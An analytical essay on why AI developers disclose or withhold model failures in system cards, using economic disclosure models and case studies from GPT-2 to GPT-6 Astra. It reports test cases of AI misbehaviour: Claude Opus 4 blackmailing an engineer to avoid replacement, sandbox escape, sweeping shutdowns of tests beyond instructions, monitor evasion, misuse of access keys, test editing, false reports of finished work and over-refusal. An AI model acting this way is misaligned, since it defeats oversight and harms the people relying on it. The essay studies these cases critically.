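Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure, such as the expense of verifying a result or the help it gives to competitors. Say the cost is 0.1. A seller exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way. Disclosing leaves it with t − 0.1, and silence earns it t/2:

t − 0.1 = t/2, so t = 0.2.

Sellers below 0.2 therefore stay silent, and buyers pay them 0.1. A seller with a quality of 0.15 could prove it, but would keep only 0.05 after paying the cost of disclosure. With this spread of quality, the cutoff is always twice the cost, and at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody discloses.

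Ronald Dye's 1985 model makes disclosure free again but changes what buyers know. Suppose only half the sellers have run the test that reveals their quality. Buyers can't tell which half, and a seller that hasn't run the test has no way to prove it. Take 200 sellers. The 100 untested ones are silent and average 0.5. Of the 100 tested ones, those below the cutoff are silent too, which adds 100t sellers averaging t/2. The average quality of all the silent sellers is

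(100 × 0.5 + 100t × t/2) / (100 + 100t) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t).

Since disclosure is free, a seller at the cutoff does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent when its quality, t, equals this average. Multiplying out gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

So about 41 tested sellers stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from the 100 untested ones. The 41 sellers' products are worth about 0.21 on average but sell for 0.41. That price is right for the silent group as a whole, so buyers don't overpay on average. The untested sellers lose, because their products are worth 0.5 on average and also sell for 0.41.

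The same calculation works for other shares of untested sellers:

| What stops the unraveling | Tested sellers stay silent below | Buyers pay a silent seller | Silent sellers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | None |
| Disclosure costs 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | All |
| 10% of sellers are untested | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 50% of sellers are untested | 0.41 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% of sellers are untested | 0.49 | 0.49 | 5% |

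Even if nine in ten sellers have run the test, about a quarter of those who ran it can withhold a bad result, because buyers can't tell whether a given seller has tested.

In Dye's model, a seller can also do better by not testing, but only in some cases. If it has no idea of its quality, a free and secret test raises its price on average from 0.41 to 0.59, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. The test stops being worthwhile if it costs more than that difference, or if the seller already suspects that its quality is below 0.41, since no likely result would then raise its price.

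Hiding the result may also have drawbacks, because knowing about a failure may oblige a company to report it, fix it or explain it in court. A company that never ran the test gets the same 0.41 without those obligations. This works only because buyers don't know who has tested. If every seller had to state whether it had run the test, none could rely on that uncertainty.

### What readers of system cards can't see

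Readers rarely know which tests a developer has run, so most system cards resemble Dye's case. Smith suggests drug trials as a natural use of the model because investors similarly can't tell whether a company already has its results.

On some subjects, a developer can't plausibly claim ignorance. It can find out what its data labelers earn, and it knows roughly how much computing power it used for training. Smith suggests that when managers clearly have the information, a cost of disclosure is a more likely explanation than ignorance. That applies to labelers' working conditions, the subject developers reported least in the survey by Reuel and colleagues.

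The theory also works only if buyers are suspicious of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as Dye would expect. But many receivers weren't skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read system cards get very little such feedback, because companies seldom reveal later what an old card left out. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

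Buyers must also understand the results, and most readers of a system card can't judge them. Even specialists need help. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A manager choosing a chatbot for a call center has none of that. If customers can't tell a good result from a mediocre one, publishing a good one gives a company little advantage over competitors that publish nothing.

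This reasoning predicts less disclosure than actually occurs. Smith cites 2020 research that found that disclosure models can't explain how often company managers forecast bad news. In these models, managers care only about the current share price. A manager who also fears a lawsuit, or wants a reputation for candor, may disclose bad news even if it lowers the share price.

Those motives probably matter at AI companies too, but there is little direct evidence beyond ten interviews and the companies' own explanations. The rest is inference from what companies chose to publish, and most of the patterns there also have an innocent explanation.

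### Customers and reputation

Reuel and colleagues did the interviews in September 2025, with people from for-profit and nonprofit developers. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviewee was describing the decision to run a test, which comes before any decision to publish the results. In Dye's terms, commercial pressure therefore helps determine which sellers are informed.

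Another interviewee said that companies buying AI focus on toxic language because it is already part of how they manage corporate risk. Bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to their reputations. This fits Reuel and colleagues' finding that the documents covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject. Developers' focus on it is defensible, since a company with limited staff should probably start with the failures its customers complain about.

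Customer demand seems to affect which subjects a developer covers more than how well it covers them. Chae and colleagues found that the most popular models on Hugging Face don't have more thorough model cards than less popular ones.

The interviewees were blunter about reputation. One said that bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, that companies don't want to look bad, and "so they just don't report anything". These remarks are the closest thing to an admission in the literature. But ten anonymous people aren't a representative sample, and the second remark may be a guess about other companies. The interviews also covered subjects like bias and energy use, not the deception and sabotage that now fill system cards, and companies' motives for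 disclosing or withholding those could differ.

Admitting a failure can cost a company sales. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that, in some tests of computer use, two Claude models had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts toward chemical weapons and other "heinous crimes". It judged the overall risk from models' own misbehavior to be low but not negligible. Axios ran the story under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Such coverage may make a model sound impressive, but it can also put off corporate buyers who worry about legal risk.

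In August an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, logged Anthropic's next risk report as an incident or hazard. The entry, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), cites concerns that Anthropic itself had disclosed. A company that publishes no risk report can't get an entry for one, so comparing developers by their number of entries penalizes the ones that disclose most.

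Admissions also invite more questions. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents during tests of its models, U.S. Rep. Casar demanded information about them. A follow-up letter from Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had "failed to fully answer", including whether it could affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Asking such questions is part of Congress's job, but other companies could conclude that disclosing some failures is worse than disclosing none.

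Candor can also improve a company's reputation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading its 186-page August report, although he found many of the admissions alarming. He had expected mistakes at least that bad but hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. His improved view depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't fully rule that out however much bad news a company publishes, which is the problem Dye described.

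### Rivalry over safety

AI companies also compete to look responsible. OpenAI called Astra the world's most aligned model on launch day and published a comparison in which Claude models misbehaved more often. A company that markets itself on safety benefits more from a detailed system card, which helps support its claims, though a bad result also hurts it more. No public interview or document shows that a developer published a particular failure to outdo a competitor, so this motive is an inference. Companies that worry more about safety may instead disclose more because they run more tests and have more to report.

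The rewards of disclosing failures are uncertain. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces US model ban amid safety warnings* (2026), Anthropic used risk-related language five times as often as OpenAI, and critics accused it of helping cause a US ban on its latest models in June. The critics may be wrong, and warning about what AI might do is different from admitting that a product failed. But an executive deciding how frankly to write the next card would probably have heard the accusation.

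### Legal exposure

The law gives companies reasons both to disclose failures early and to say little about them. A company that knew of a failure and said nothing is in a worse legal position when the failure hurts someone, and Smith lists fear of litigation among the reasons that ordinary companies volunteer bad news. But California's penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk encourage caution, and the easiest way to avoid a false statement is often to make a vague one or none. This could explain some of the hedged comparisons in system cards, such as "somewhat more often", though scientific caution about noisy tests could also explain them.

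Reporting duties also give companies a reason not to look for failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that the duties start once a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of records to find four models that had reached the open internet, and it published what it found. A company that didn't search would have had nothing to report.

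In the same week, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Companies don't often ask for new obligations, but disclosure theory suggests that a relatively open company might, because a universal rule removes the advantage its competitors get from staying silent. OpenAI may also think the rule would make AI safer. The request is consistent with either motive or both.

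### Competitors and attackers

A competitor can use an admission in its sales pitch, though there isn't much evidence that this happens, and failure rates from different companies are rarely comparable. Competitors can learn more from how a failure came about. When DeepSeek described the training methods that hadn't worked for R1, it saved other developers the trouble of trying them. Economists call the harm a company suffers when competitors use what it discloses a proprietary cost. Smith explains that its size depends on who else benefits from the news. A company will be happy to publish good news that discourages its competitors, but companies tend to stay silent if the news helps competitors produce more.

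Evidence about how much AI speeds up a developer's own research could show competitors what to copy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, was based on internal data, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential material that might help its competitors move faster.

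That reason is self-interested, but it can also be a safety argument if faster competitors would take less care. The conclusions that Anthropic left in give some support to that explanation. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review too, and if it had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, it would have had good reason to contest the statement about the threshold.

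About two weeks earlier, METR staff had reviewed the same risk report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, whereas the later study drew on far more private data. This suggests that redactions increase with access, as one would expect if Anthropic is protecting trade secrets. If so, the best-informed outside reviews may be the hardest for readers to check.

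A precise account of how someone got past a filter helps the next person do it, so developers have a reason to describe such a weakness in general terms or to wait until they have fixed it. Security researchers do the same with ordinary software. But readers can't tell whether a developer withheld a detail for security or to avoid embarrassment.

### Staff and outside researchers

Many people at these companies could contradict a misleading report, and some of them care a great deal about safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic saying that the industry had put competition ahead of safety, according to the Next Web article on the transcript search. Managers may well write with such people in mind, but no source shows that staff forced a company to include a particular failure in a system card.

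The best evidence of internal argument comes from a review that Anthropic published in its August risk report. Anthropic let a copy of Claude Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels and documents, then asked it whether part of the report misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model's review described that part as candid and largely faithful. It also reported that the decision to raise the stated level of risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The side that wanted the higher rating won, although Anthropic could easily have defended the old one, since it wrote that its own arguments probably still supported it.

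Outside researchers have a clearer record of getting companies to disclose more. DeepSeek added safety results to its R1 paper when journal referees asked for them, and within two days of the protests Anthropic stopped secretly weakening some of Fable 5's answers. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. In each case the critics had something specific to complain about, which would have been harder with a failure that nobody had mentioned.

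### What is easy to measure

Some gaps exist because nobody has a good test, so developers have no result to withhold. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content gets more attention because people know how to measure it, while other social effects are "fairly nebulous". Another said that designing new ways to evaluate them is "incredibly time consuming". A nonprofit developer said it lacked the research staff.

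This probably also favors some of the newer failures. A program can check thousands of times overnight whether a coding agent edited the tests it was supposed to pass. It is much harder to check whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice over months of conversation. So the card reports a failure rate for cheating but not for biased career advice, regardless of which matters more to the public.

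Partial measurement may also discourage disclosure. Einhorn and Ziv (2007) modeled companies whose accounts cover some parts of the business but not others. In their model, the imbalance distorts how managers run the company, which makes them less inclined to gather information and disclose it voluntarily. An AI developer could plausibly reduce the failures that standard tests measure and lose interest in the rest, but nobody has shown this for system cards.

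Difficulty doesn't fully explain why developers leave things out. They reported environmental impact fairly consistently in 2022 and then largely stopped. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies can report it when they want to, and that incentives changed. Emissions depend on where the electricity comes from, and one interviewee said that some data center operators won't reveal even a zip code. This partly excuses developers, but the same obstacle presumably existed in 2022.

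### The reasons companies give

Developers sometimes explain why they publish. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report on sabotage risk, describes itself as "practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations". This fairly modest explanation is believable, because a company that expects to have to write such documents will want to make its early mistakes while the stakes are low.

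Anthropic gave a more ambitious reason with its August 2026 report, saying it disclosed failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. It admitted in the report that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable.

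The admission fits Anthropic's account of its motive well, since a company interested only in its image would have had little reason to volunteer it. But Anthropic published the gap along with a reassuring result. It had a model search every message from the contractors, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations not accounted for by its own teams or deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic might have been just as open if they had found a real plot, but we can't tell from this case. To its credit, it also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

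Companies explain their redactions more briefly. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". These grounds closely match the exception in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic showed the removed text to an internal team that stress-tests its arguments. Both grounds are reasonable, but the second is open to broad interpretation, because a serious failure is almost always commercially sensitive and the company decides how much the public would benefit from knowing about it.

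In its review of the August report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, criticized the company for fully redacting an incident that Claude described as among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but left the incident out.

Outsiders have rarely been able to compare a private safety document with its public version. METR did so for the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed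 this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

This finding concerned a capability rather than a failure, and the public sentence fairly summarized the central estimate. Anthropic could have cut the rest as unnecessary detail. But the omitted uncertainty mattered more to readers than the estimate did. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and the change would have given competitors almost no new information.

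## Do admitted failures advertise how capable the model is?

Some critics think companies publish alarming findings because the findings make good publicity. A model that breaks out of a locked-down computer must be very good with computers, so a company that admits to the escape is also advertising the model's skill.

A developer that discloses a dangerous capability, such as finding unknown software flaws, is almost by definition advertising its model's skill, whatever its reasons for disclosing it. Other failures vary in how much skill they take. Blackmail takes some, because the model has to notice a secret and work out who wants to keep it, while inventing a court case takes none. The charge is that developers give skilled failures more prominence than their seriousness deserves, because such failures make a model look powerful.

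### Where the charge comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating products such as emotion-reading AI, defines it as criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. Vinsel was writing about critics, such as academics who accept a company's claims about its invention and then warn of its dangers. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended the essay on social media as an account of work that magnifies a technology's "imagined dangers".

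Others applied the idea to the companies themselves. Vice introduced an interview with Vinsel by suggesting that people warn of ruinous technology "when they're selling something". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects arguments that technology companies gain from talk of existential risk, the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. According to these arguments, such talk attracts investors by making the technology sound powerful. It also gives executives influence over regulation, lets them support rules for future systems while avoiding rules for the ones they already sell, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance.

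In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favor. The following April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few organizations. Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, called this "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI had faced the same accusation in 2019.

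In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, the technology writer Om Malik (2026) described Anthropic's approach as "authority posing as confessional cosplay". His complaint is partly about the name Mythos, since a myth is a story that people receive rather than verify. But the complaint also reflects a real problem, because outsiders can't easily check how dangerous a model is if they can't use it.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the charge of seeking publicity by noting that Elon Musk, a frequent target, gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics made the charge. The donation is some evidence that Musk was sincere, but a sincere person can still benefit from publicity, and the donation doesn't explain why a company puts a particular test in a system card. Developers have mostly answered the charge by explaining particular releases.

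### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. The company released a much smaller version, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

OpenAI warned that GPT-2 had a dangerous capability, but the public evidence for it was mainly samples of fluent text, which OpenAI acknowledged picking by hand. It also admitted ordinary failures. GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics, only about half its attempts were reasonable.

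Press coverage focused on the danger. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. An essay at Zeus News quoted both headlines and complained that the world had lost its mind over a "slightly bigger, slightly more coherent language model". The EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better and warned of the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

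In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) set out the case that OpenAI was motivated by publicity. OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, and as a nonprofit it could expect news coverage to bring in donations. Lowe had interned at OpenAI and was inclined to believe its stated reasons, but conceded that outsiders couldn't know. Lowe also thought the risks of misuse deserved serious attention even if OpenAI was mainly after hype.

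OpenAI defended the decision as an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. The Next Web reported that Jack Clark, its policy director, did not expect the delay to stop bad actors, but thought someone had to start a conversation about when to publish. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By November the full model was out, and Sophos (2019) quoted the company as having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI listed the lack of misuse among its reasons for going ahead.

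OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was wrong, or at least much too early. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a similar model for about $20. He quoted Clark's later reflection that people can be right about a future development but are unlikely to get its timing right. It would be hard to tell an honest mistake from deliberate hype here. OpenAI had no product on sale in 2019, so it lost little or no revenue by withholding the model.

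### GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4

In 2023, GPT-4 deceived a worker about a CAPTCHA when the worker half-jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Researchers from the Alignment Research Center had set the task and operated the web browser for the model. They concluded that the early version they tested was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without human help, which hardly advertises its capability. Many news reports said that GPT-4 had tricked a human but left out the researchers' help and their conclusion.

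The blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025 became at least as famous. Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version, where the replacement shared the model's values and was more capable, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic said it had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with the company's decision-makers.

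Headlines generally said that Anthropic's new model, Opus 4, resorted to blackmail when someone tried to shut it down. This makes the model sound cunning, but it could also put off customers who would be letting it read their email. A month later, Anthropic published tests of sixteen models from several developers, and most of them resorted to blackmail too. In a similar scenario, Opus 4 and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash both did so in 96% of runs. If Anthropic had wanted blackmail to show how advanced Opus 4 was, publishing these results would have worked against that aim.

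### Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview card of April 2026 fits the charge that admitted failures advertise capability better than any earlier document. In the card, Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic added in a footnote that its own safety policy didn't require this. Supporters can cite the footnote as evidence of voluntary restraint, and critics can cite it as a sign that Anthropic chose the restriction for effect.

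The card also contains the best-known story about the model. In a test, a simulated user told an earlier version to escape from a secured computer and find a way to contact the researcher running the test. The model got onto the internet and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

The model had therefore completed its assigned task by escaping, and its failure was the posting. Anthropic notes in another footnote that the secured computer was separate from the system running the model, and that the model showed no ability to reach its own weights (the numbers that make it up) or any internal systems. Outside testers also reported that the model failed a harder test, in which it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

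Futurism's retelling included the sandwich and the model's attempts in other tests to hide forbidden actions. One report listed by the AI Incident Database said the model had gone online "without authorisation", although the simulated user had told it to break out. Other coverage was about the capability itself. A Fortune headline quoted Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, calling for urgent international cooperation over the model's cybersecurity abilities.

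Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. It explained how both could be true by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. The comparison reasonably explains why rare failures matter more in a capable model, but it also presents the model's risk as a sign of its skill. Anthropic does the same in the section's heading, which refers to "rare, highly-capable reckless actions".

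All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, so Anthropic could report them and reassure customers at the same time. But it also wrote that the tendencies were not completely absent from the new one, and urged its partners not to use it where a reckless action could do lasting harm. Anthropic admitted, too, that it hadn't known how risky the earlier versions were when it first let staff use them, because its automated tests didn't simulate long sessions on networked computers well. That admission is about Anthropic's judgment and probably doesn't help sell the model.

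Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that the comparison with GPT-2 was misleading. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 out of general caution about what it might do, whereas releasing Mythos Preview would have given any attacker who could pay for access a large supply of working exploits. The danger from Mythos Preview was much more specific, but it also made for better advertising.

About nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered public version of a model in the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that it cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. That sequence of warning, scarcity and a high price would work well as marketing, but a cautious company might have followed it too. Anthropic had said in April that it was working on safeguards for a general release.

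### Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra included a long section on cybersecurity. In it, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the highest risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI also described testing the model, without the safeguards in its products, on software flaws from the previous three months. Astra "even discovered and used two previously unknown zero-day vulnerabilities", which are flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the makers.

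The passage reads much more like praise than an admission. It uses the word "even", which signals an impressive result, and it appears among scores on which Astra far outperformed its predecessor. On this test, Astra's rate was 39.0% and its predecessor's was 5.5%.

The two flaws do have some scientific value. OpenAI ran the test because Astra might have done well on older tests by memorizing flaws it saw in training, and it could not have memorized flaws that nobody had found. California's disclosure law may also partly explain the disclosure, but OpenAI could have complied in the system card without presenting the finding to customers.

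OpenAI also reserved Astra's more advanced hacking skills for a program called Daybreak, with less restrictive safeguards to follow in the coming weeks. This looks a little like the bomb shelter that Altman mocked in April. But Altman had also promised broader releases, and OpenAI offered Astra to all its paying subscribers within days.

### Failures that flatter nobody

Many admitted failures take no special skill. The Mythos Preview card describes one in the same list as the sandbox escape. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one test that was no longer useful, and it shut down every similar test at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. A tired employee could have done the same. Anthropic put the escape first in the list and the shutdown last.

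Ordinary failures appear even later in the card. The escape is on page 55, the tests for made-up facts begin on page 94, and the tests for needlessly refusing harmless requests are in an appendix, on page 221. Anthropic gives a sensible reason for using an appendix, saying that tests of everyday conversation matter less for a model with so few users. But its cards for widely available models follow a similar order.

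Google does the opposite in its short cards. But a sentence saying that a model may state false things gives reporters little to write about, since that has been true of every chatbot. They do cover invented facts when someone gets into trouble for them, as when a New York judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing nonexistent cases. *Views on AI aren't binary* points out that media companies also profit from frightening stories about AI, so the press would probably give the escape more coverage than the shutdown, whatever order Anthropic put them in.

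Developers put some dull failures in launch posts, usually when the numbers have improved. OpenAI advertised that Astra misstates its own abilities less often, and in the GPT-5 system card it had highlighted a drop in false claims of finished work. Anthropic reported Mythos 5's higher rate of destructive actions, such as deleting files, only in the system card.

Admitting to needless refusals can flatter a company, because excessive caution sounds responsible. In a June statement, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. OpenAI likewise warned customers that Astra's safety checks might interrupt legitimate work.

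### What a marketing motive would predict

A disclosure that makes a model look good is weak evidence of the developer's motive, because a candid developer would have published it too. Suppose a candid company would report a sandbox escape 90% of the time, and a company seeking publicity would always report it. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should, after seeing the report, put the probability of publicity-seeking at only about 53%. Choices that the two companies would make differently are better evidence.

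If developers use failures that show a model's skill as advertising, those failures should appear in the launch post, where customers will see them. Mythos Preview is missing from the comparison below because Anthropic didn't sell it to the public.

| Launch post | Dangerous capabilities | Misbehavior that took skill | Ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam, as the reason for withholding the model | None reported | Repetition, fires under water |
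| GPT-4, March 2023 | A short passage on risks | CAPTCHA deception absent | Invented facts, reasoning errors |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A mention of stronger safeguards | Blackmail absent | Shortcuts on tasks, as an improvement |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, biology and chemistry, with filters for each | Use of another employee's access token absent | Overly strict filters; destructive actions absent |
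| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical threshold, two unknown flaws | Evading monitors, in four sentences; reading Slack with an extracted key absent | Misstated abilities, as an improvement |

Developers describe dangerous capabilities in these posts but mostly leave out skilled misbehavior. OpenAI even described Astra's ability to evade monitoring more narrowly in the post than in the card, the opposite of what a company would do to boast about it. This makes commercial sense, because a security team will pay for a model that finds unknown flaws, but no customer wants one that takes passwords without permission.

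The charge therefore seems largely right about dangerous capabilities and largely wrong about misbehavior, at least in the launch posts. A company might still report a model's blackmail in the system card and rely on reporters to find it, which would get attention while keeping the alarming story out of its sales material. Five launches are too few to rule this out.

Developers also disclosed many details that made the failures less dramatic, which a company seeking publicity would be expected to leave out. OpenAI wrote that GPT-2 needed several tries to produce a good sample, and that GPT-4 was ineffective on its own. Anthropic wrote that it had left Opus 4 only two options, and that Mythos Preview failed to escape from an up-to-date sandbox. These details make it less likely that the companies were trying to exaggerate, though a cynical company could include them to protect itself and expect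 the headlines to omit them.

The detail about the sandwich in the park is evidence that admitted failures also serve as advertising. It tells a specialist nothing about the risk, and an editor concerned only with safety would have cut it. But the researchers may have included it because they enjoy a good anecdote, and Anthropic put it in a footnote, where fewer readers would see it.

### What it costs to sound dangerous

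Developers sometimes make commercial sacrifices because of the risks they warn about. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of a Mythos-class model, and OpenAI accepted stronger safeguards for Astra that interrupt some customers' work. These sacrifices make it less likely that the warnings were empty, but the warnings could still be marketing. Companies routinely spend money on advertising, and economists have argued since the 1970s that expensive advertising can persuade customers partly because it is expensive.

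Anthropic faced a larger and less welcome consequence in June. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government later relented, and Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that access would return on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order.

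Nothing public shows that Anthropic's own warnings caused the ban, though critics blamed them for it. The letter cited national security without giving details, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* recalled a political dispute earlier in the year, when relations broke down after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Years of warnings may still have made officials quicker to believe that the model was dangerous.

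In its June reply, Anthropic played down the danger, saying the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. This is compatible with its April warnings about what a Mythos-class model could do without filters, convenient as it sounds, because the reply was about what one jailbreak had got past those filters.

The suspension is good evidence of the effect of sounding dangerous, but poor evidence of why Anthropic wrote the Mythos Preview card as it did, because the company can't have known in April that it would lose its two best models for most of June. The publicity is also poor evidence of motive. *Views on AI aren't binary* warns that academics and campaigners can unintentionally promote companies' interests when they talk about existential risk, and a company's own safety researchers can do the same.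 They may report an escape because it worries them, even as the sales team welcomes the headlines.

Evidence that companies disclose failures in order to advertise their models would have to come from inside the companies, such as a draft in which someone moved a finding toward the front because reporters would like it, or a message asking for a scarier example. No such document is public. OpenAI, at least, must have known that disclosures can have this effect. It had seen the headlines about GPT-2 in 2019, and its chief executive had described a competitor's warnings as marketing five months before OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

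## Do outside tests find the same weaknesses?

Outsiders can check whether a company published the right failures, though they can't see why it published a particular one. Some test the model before release with access from the developer, some test the public version, and others only study the documents. Their results often seem to contradict the developer's. Many of these contradictions shrink when the two tests are compared, but a few do not.

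An outside tester can agree with a developer in three ways. They may both identify the same failure, such as a model claiming to have done work it hasn't done. They may both find that the new model does better than its predecessor, or both find that it does worse. They may also measure similar failure rates.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model invents citations in 2% of answers, down from 4% for the previous model, and an outsider finds 20%, down from 40%. Both found the same weakness and an improvement, but at different rates, probably because the outsider asked harder questions. If the outsider had instead found a rise from 1% to 2%, the rates for the new model would match, but the outsider's results would contradict the developer's claim of improvement. Matching rates therefore mean little unless the tests are similar. The direction of change is usually more reliable, because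 a harder test is harder for both models, but an outsider can only measure the change by testing both.

### Astra and the limits of its task

OpenAI advertised in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the model never attacked the forbidden target in the company's honeypot test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested Astra before release and found that it often went outside its assigned task.

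AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the network by writing the response to every command, including the replies of the imaginary programmers Astra contacted. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers also turned off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt without them.

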